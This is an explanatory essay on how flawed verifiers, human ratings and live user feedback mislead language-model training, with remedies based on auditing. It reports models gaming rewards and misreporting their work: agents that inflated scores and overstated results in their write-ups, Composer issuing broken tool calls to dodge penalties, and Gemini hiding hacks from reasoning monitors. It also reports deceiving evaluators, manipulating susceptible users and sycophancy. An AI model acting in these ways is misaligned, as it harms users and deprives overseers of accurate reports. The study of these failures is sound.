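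The researchers then ran 51 more training runs with OLMo. Each run rewarded a different three-word phrase that had appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
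| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with good answers became more common as those answers did, and this produced a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and associated with bad answers, and the model eventually kept repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" was also associated with bad answers, but it was rarer. Correct answers without it also earned rewards, and the phrase disappeared before it did any harm.

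Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a single number, the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and their examples suggest that the product is a poor measure of damage. The product is about −0.008 for "let me verify", which was harmless, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which destroyed the model's ability. It is positive for both phrases that caused a plateau. The sign therefore helps to predict the kind of failure, but a small difference in size can separate a harmless phrase from one that destroys the model's ability.

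The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen got worse before beginning to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all and learned almost normally, probably because a wrong answer with the word then earned only half a point on average, less than they could earn by learning to add.

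A developer would struggle to use this predictor in practice, because calculating the conditional advantage requires true rewards for a sample of answers, and someone has to suspect the trigger first. The results also depend on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which had only held back the two original models, made this one collapse at every tolerance the researchers tried except the tightest.

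### Leaky tests that did little harm

Real verifiers have unintended errors. MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass all of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one copy of a small coding model with these tests and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang kept everything else the same and repeated the comparison five times.

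The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on exercises they had not trained on, and the true gap was very unlikely to exceed 0.75. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set of tests rejected and found that just under half were actually wrong, so part of the inflation was not real error.

That still leaves more than a thousand rewards for faulty code, and these errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. They seem to have done little harm because the wrong programs had nothing in common. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 were different. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long. By contrast, "python" worked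 on every sum, so a model that learned the trick on one problem could use it on the next.

The result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by current standards. These models found no general weakness in the tests, but a more capable model might. Other automatic checkers have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic exercise in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only the labels. Models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems.

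Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model worse while its reward goes up. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never refuses a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p × (1 − q), and it falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

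Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers at first, and 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can discover this from the training record alone, even if it includes every problem, answer and reward, because the record would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Similarly, the agent studied by Everitt and colleagues observed the same rewards in two opposite worlds. Zhang could measure the leak only because another set of tests existed.

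### When people judge the answers

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask people to judge the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so training can strengthen a bias just because it tends to accompany good answers.

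Raters may also see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Suppose an agent tries to install software and the rater sees only a log of its work. If the installation fails and the log is full of error messages, the agent gets a low rating. If the agent suppresses the messages, the same failure looks like a success. Lang and colleagues showed that training on such ratings can favour agents that make their results look better than they are, or that do unnecessary work to impress the rater. This can happen even with careful raters if they cannot see everything that matters. Moya and colleagues later proved a similar limit for automatic verifiers.

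In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced the evaluators more often but gave no more correct answers. The evaluators' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. The researchers had not set out to train a deceptive model. The answers had become harder to judge, though the evaluators were no less careful than before.

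Later studies found a similar problem when language models replaced the human raters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak model checked medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a stronger judge, which could apply the list more accurately but could not correct flaws in the list. Other judges that compared whole answers without the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions.

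### A susceptible minority

An average rating can hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings when manipulated. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

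This works because a conversation contains clues about the user. If a model had to treat everyone alike, manipulation that pleased 2% of users and annoyed the other 98% would lower its average rating. A model that can tell the users apart can manipulate only the 2% and earn high ratings from both groups. It can therefore exploit the error even though the error is rare, and an auditor could easily miss it. Someone reading 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

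Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* whether such users could make a model less honest in general. They simulated conversations with an AI therapist in 50 situations. In one, an office worker with a history of alcoholism wants to start binge drinking again. The simulated users, some "biased" and others benign, rated the therapist, and the researchers retrained it on the highest-rated conversations. They trained a second version to also avoid the lowest-rated ones.

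They then gave the models an unrelated test of deception. A model that had learned only from benign users behaved deceptively in 27.9% of cases. When 10% of the users were biased, the rate was 30.5% for the first version and 31.1% for the second. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that a small minority can do noticeable damage, but the increase amounts to only around five answers, since the percentages imply a test of about 180 questions. The increase was also smaller when 20% of the users were biased. The evidence is stronger for the first version when every user was biased, as its rate reached 36.5%. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, scores fell with as few as 5% biased users. The study therefore gives some reason to think that the damage can spread beyond the conversations that caused it, but it does not establish how few biased users are enough.

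### How agreement earns a higher reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which training increases it. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the answer's score from the reward model, and let β measure how strongly training pushes towards high scores. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It follows that

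change in the rate of agreement = covariance of A and exp(βr) / average of exp(βr)

The covariance and the average are both computed over the answers the model gives before training. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the user are over-represented among high-scoring answers. When β is small, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

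Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees half a point higher than every answer that corrects the belief. Training raises the rate of agreement to 29% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 4. If the model never agreed with the belief before training, the rate would stay at zero.

Under stronger training, a type of answer can become more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so very gentle training would make them rarer. But with β at 1, the few agreeing answers that score 3 dominate, and the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 31%.

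Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to whether raters prefer an agreeing answer or a correcting one, and how strongly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% do in the tenth. A standard reward model that fits these choices will give correcting answers a higher reward on average, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine. Sycophancy can grow even if raters don't share a political or factual opinion. If they favour whichever view the user expressed, a reward model can learn to reward agreement from data that covers both sides of an argument.

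To see how common the problem is, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

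The gap therefore predicted the direction of change, but the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The overall effect of training depends on which prompts it includes and how large the gaps are. The 128 answers may also differ from those the model would normally give, because it was instructed to write them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, but they did not test this. An independent rater may not share the user's mistake. Chat products such as GPT-4o usually collect feedback from the users themselves.

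### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

A developer could catch raters' mistakes by asking them to explain their choices, if their preferences are stable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who chose the better answer from pairs of AI answers. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

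The page did not show the other answer, so some people may have forgotten which one they had picked. The swaps also changed what people saw rather than the labels a developer would store. The experiment shows that asking for a justification is a poor way to find wrong labels, but it does not measure how many labels are wrong.

Wu isolated the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, the reward models agreed with the raters' original choices 0.9 percentage points less often, a drop few developers would notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved at 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one.

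Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the 30% with the weakest preferences almost destroyed it. Real raters are presumably more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so a test that swaps labels at random may underestimate the damage from their mistakes.

With half the labels swapped, J is zero and the labels contain no information about quality. Wu used a reward model trained on such labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers. As the number of answers grew, this model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored that answer no higher than one picked at random. The corrupted model's scores tended to rise with the length of the answer, so a language model trained on them might have learned to write longer answers.

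### Small models and simulated people

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses, so the pattern is not limited to the smallest models. The survey includes no studies of how errors in checking long tasks affect the training of agents.

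Injected errors are also simpler than real ones, which can occur together. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English and accepted any other answer containing "Certainly". Qwen learned to answer in Chinese without using the English word, and its progress was only delayed. OLMo, trained with the same verifier, collapsed completely. Neither error alone had made OLMo collapse, so testing a verifier for one weakness at a time could miss the worst outcome.

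In the experiments on susceptible users, language models played the users. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users cannot capture the full variety of real people, and explain that recruiting people with harmful biases would be expensive and raise privacy problems. Wu's raters were real people, but nobody trained a model on their choices. Among these studies of human feedback, only Wen and colleagues measured how training a model changed real people's ability to judge its answers, and their evaluators worked under time limits on questions they had not chosen.

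## What have language models learned from users' reactions in live products?

People who give feedback in a live product are using it for their own reasons, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check their conversations against. OpenAI and Cursor have each described training models on real users' reactions, and in both cases a model learned something the company did not want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

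On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

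OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether users like it. It weights each signal and adjusts the model towards answers with a high combined score. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

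Two changes that are harmless separately could together make a model favor flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' reactions score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the first change gives users' reactions a fifth of the weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the second shifts another fifth from the primary signal to users' reactions, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

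The thumbs signal was only one possible cause. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data, among other things. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change may have contributed. Neither of its statements describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes the role of memory more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models with and without a user profile directly before the question. The profile made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have corrected or questioned the user. The models weren't trained between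 the two conditions, so a model can become more sycophantic without learning anything from feedback.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI measured these reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product.

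The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of user reaction. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on their ratings then records an improvement. The recommender system that Pagan and colleagues simulated had a similar problem, because new clicks could not reveal an error that the recommendations had created.

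OpenAI's expert testers provided more independent evidence. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its required pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

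By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help if people come to regret advice they enjoyed at first, but people who never discover that the advice was bad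 may stay satisfied.

### Rewarding a programmer's next keystroke

Programmers who use AI can often discover mistakes faster than people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, because bad code may fail as soon as it runs. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Cursor Tab, which suggests the programmer's next change. She can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model behind Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

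ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, then

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The rewards reflect how much of a nuisance Cursor considers a bad suggestion. With rewards of 0.85 and −0.15, the threshold would be 15%. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used that threshold in about 2022, but applied it with a separate filter.

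Cursor says that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, programmers who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The model had become better at withholding suggestions, which is useful to someone trying to concentrate, but the figures don't show that the suggestions themselves had improved. As ZenML points out, a model can raise its acceptance rate just by leaving out its least promising suggestions.

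Acceptance is also only a proxy for good code, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and later find a mistake in it. When the model shows no suggestion, nobody learns whether she would have accepted one.

### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Cursor extended this approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments, but a simulation can reproduce the computer much more accurately than it can reproduce the user. Cursor therefore puts a version of Composer into its product, records users' responses, and converts them into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version for any serious decline, releases it if it passes, and repeats the process.

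The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on reactions to the current version of the model. Reactions to an older version may be about behaviour that has since changed, and training on them increases the risk of strengthening a habit past the point where it helps. Individual reactions are very noisy, so each cycle uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

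In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model's response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two depend on users' reactions, as OpenAI's favourable results did. But an edit's survival is probably better evidence than a thumbs-up, since programmers have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work.

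Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so the model could avoid a penalty by writing one.

If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a serious attempt earns −0.6 on average. If the model issues a broken call instead, Cursor discards the example, which in the simplest form of this training has the same effect as a reward of zero. Each recorded failure makes serious attempts at such tasks less likely, but nothing makes broken calls less likely, so they gradually become more common. On a task with an 80% chance of success, a serious attempt earns 0.6 on average, so a broken call would earn the model less.

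This fits Jackson and colleagues' observation that Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then earn −1, and a serious attempt would again be the better choice. The Tab model's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, and Cursor wanted that model to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. But a programmer who has asked Composer to complete a task gets nothing from a broken call.

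Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This habit was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A flaw in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, even when the model was already asking too much. Without a correction, the share of responses that contained edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

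In both cases, the model's own behaviour determined which failures were recorded, so it could learn the wrong lesson even from accurate records. Both errors are exploitable, although neither required a user to report anything false.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live reactions creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since a model can exploit a flaw anywhere between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when it fails, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw in the system.

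Cursor adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. This is true by definition, but whether the reward does capture what users want is in doubt. Cursor's two examples also give the argument only limited support. A user who received a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but Cursor had been discarding the examples that could have recorded that annoyance. The company discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, and it does not say that users' complaints led to either discovery.

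The argument is strongest when users notice a fault soon, dislike it, and respond in a way that the company records. An immediate crash meets these conditions. A hidden security flaw may not, because the programmer keeps the code and the edit counts as a success until someone finds the flaw months later. When Cursor wrote its account, feedback on Composer's suggested edits usually arrived within an hour.

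Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems right for tasks whose results are easy to test. But a user who has no time to read a long program may judge it by appearance, as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

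GPT-4o is a harder case for the argument because many users apparently liked the fault. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message may be pleased to hear that she should, and may never find out what would have happened if the model had advised her to wait. When she gives the answer a thumbs-up, she is honestly reporting her reaction, and her rating becomes a false positive only when OpenAI treats it as evidence that the advice was good.

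Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how often people prefer agreement in three public datasets of people's choices between AI answers. They used a language model to judge how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. The model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of the 299 examples checked. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

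| People choosing between answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Paid workers acting as if they had written the requests | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Paid annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly preferred answers that agreed with them, and in about half of the comparisons on Chatbot Arena, both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference was for agreement with correct claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people because people generally like being flattered.

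But the exception concerns conversations in which flattery could do real harm. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships with other people, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the stakes were high. The annotators in five countries showed no similar pattern, which suggests that the choice of raters matters a great deal. However, the datasets also contained different questions and answers, which may explain part of the difference.

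Average user reactions can hide the fact that a few users reward manipulation, as they did in the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong even if users reward agreement mainly when their claims are correct.

Users helped to expose the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI included their feedback in the evidence it monitored over the weekend, and it thanked those who had spoken up. Users may have noticed the problem because flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes obvious and irritating when it is repeated. People can describe such a pattern in a written complaint, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one answer. Their objections reached OpenAI only after it had released the model to everyone, and apparently not through the numbers it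 had used to approve the release.

### When the model describes its own work

Users and developers also rely on what a model writes about its own actions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

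A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by continuing to use it without mentioning it. The second option often earns more reward, because the shortcut may still score highly on the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

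If the features fairly measure how often the model cheated, these figures imply that there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the 126, so unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. But a developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. The model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the case does not involve users' reactions, but it is a clear example of what happens when developers train on a model's report of its own behaviour. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes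 in its reasoning.

Models can also write misleading reports when nobody is training them on those reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Two agents, running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each used 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to try to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

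Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. It appeared to copy older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Yet both agents' write-ups implied success, describing the methods at length and barely acknowledging the earlier work they drew on.

Both agents had also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so repeating even a useless method often enough will eventually produce a good result. If scores typically vary by one point around their average, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above it. The agents' working records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model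 that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repetition only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report did not mention it.

Owen and Bye were unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They could correct the scores because they had the agents' working records and checked the results themselves. A user who saw only the final report might have rated the work highly. If a company then trained on that rating, it would reward the overstatement along with any good work. Epoch AI did no such training, so its test doesn't show how the models came to overstate their work or whether user feedback would make them do it more.

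A larger test produced similar results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 scientific papers written by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026). Only three of the nine agents produced even one paper that passed the integrity review. This was also an evaluation, with scientists looking for faults. Someone who reads an agent's report to get on with her own work is likely to check it less carefully before rating it.

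## How can wrong feedback be detected and corrected?

Suppose the health department's file shows that 80% of the kitchens it acted on are now safe. The file would show this if every entry were correct, but also if only 20 of every 100 kitchens were safe and inspectors passed all 20 along with 60 of the 80 unsafe ones. We can't tell which is true from the reported rate alone.

More data does not help. With 100,000 entries, the department would know the reported rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but both explanations would still fit. An A/B test that uses the same reports has the same weakness. If a new warning letter raises the reported rate from 80% to 85%, the letter may have made more kitchens safe, or the share of safe kitchens may still be 20%, with inspectors now passing 81% of the unsafe ones instead of 75%.

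Moya and colleagues proved that even someone who knows that a verifier has accepted some wrong answers cannot work out from the training record which ones they are. Any method of guessing will mislabel a given answer at least half the time under some set of true outcomes consistent with the record. Therefore, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also reducing the number of correct ones.

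Reports can still give reason to suspect errors. Cross-checking exposed repeated claims by Ukrainian drone units, and a case of food poisoning contradicts a "safe" mark. But these checks catch only errors that leave evidence, and measuring how many they miss requires information from outside the reports.

### Checking a sample of cases

The most direct source of such information is an audit sample. The department could send its best inspectors, unannounced, to some of the kitchens in the file and compare their findings with the entries. This gives t, the share of true successes reported as successes, and f, the share of failures reported as successes. As before, J is t − f, and the reported success rate is f + J × the true rate. Rearranging gives:

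true success rate = (reported success rate − f) / J

Suppose the audit finds that the file records 95% of safe kitchens and 60% of unsafe ones as safe. J is then 0.35, and a reported rate of 80% implies a true rate of (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.35, or about 57%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They also show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − t), which is 92% in this example, and too low when the true rate is above it.

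The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the audit only estimates t and f. Let r be the reported rate from n reports, s the corrected rate, and a and b the numbers of true failures and true successes in the audit. Lee and colleagues give the variance of s as approximately:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − s)² × f(1 − f)/a + s² × t(1 − t)/b] / J²

With 5,000 reports and an audit of 100 safe and 100 unsafe kitchens, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 71%. If inspectors had passed 85% of unsafe kitchens instead of 60%, J would be 0.1 and the interval would run from about 18% to 97%. Collecting more reports would hardly narrow this interval, since nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the audit. The formula divides by J, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes the case where J is zero.

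A department with such poor reports might do better to ignore them. If it chose 200 kitchens at random and counted the safe ones, its margin of error would be about 7 points, half that of the corrected figure. The correction is worthwhile when the reports are good. If the file recorded 95% of safe kitchens and 5% of unsafe ones as safe, the corrected figure's margin would fall to about 4 points.

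Another method, PPI++, starts with the true success rate in the audit sample and adjusts it for the difference between the reported rates in the sample and in the whole file. It relies less on the reports when they are poor, so its estimates worsen more gradually as J falls. But the audited cases have to be representative of the file. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works if the audit contains an unusual number of failures, provided the reporting errors depend only on the true outcome.

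Every version requires auditors who can find the truth. If an owner hides his cellar from even the best inspectors, they will confirm the false report.

Audits are also slow. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes an audit of 600 training examples for a task in which a model turns ordinary questions into database queries. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it. They found errors in 372 of the examples. But models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the original.

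Developers can save effort by checking feedback where errors are likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of the flawed programming tests that Zhang studied. Sampling 16 answers per exercise was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these errors.

### Why one average correction fails

Recall the dishonest owners. Closing a restaurant works 60% of the time and inspectors judge the result correctly, while a warning letter works 30% of the time and owners report 70% of the failures as successes. If the department uses each action 100 times and audits everything together, it finds that 49 of 110 failures appear as successes. Applying that single figure to both actions makes matters worse:

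| Action | Reported success | After one shared correction | After separate corrections (true rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Letter | 79% | 62% | 30% |

The shared correction gets the department's overall success rate exactly right, at 45%. But it widens the false advantage of letters from 19 points to 34, because dividing by J magnifies every difference between the actions, including the part that false reports created.

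*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in comparisons of language models. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from one small model and only 0.09 for answers from another. In one biology comparison, using a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In simulations where the true gap between the models was 5 points and J was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse estimate than no correction.

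Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison. This requires much of the measurement that a shared correction was meant to avoid, and it helps only if the auditor thinks of the right groups. If a chatbot manipulates the 2% of users who are susceptible, a random audit of 200 conversations will include about four with those users, too few to estimate an error rate even if the auditor knows what to look for.

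### Why corrections expire

The error rates of feedback also change as the system being judged changes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solutions came from stronger models.

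Wrong solutions from the weaker models often contained contradictions or other obvious mistakes. The stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked much like correct ones.

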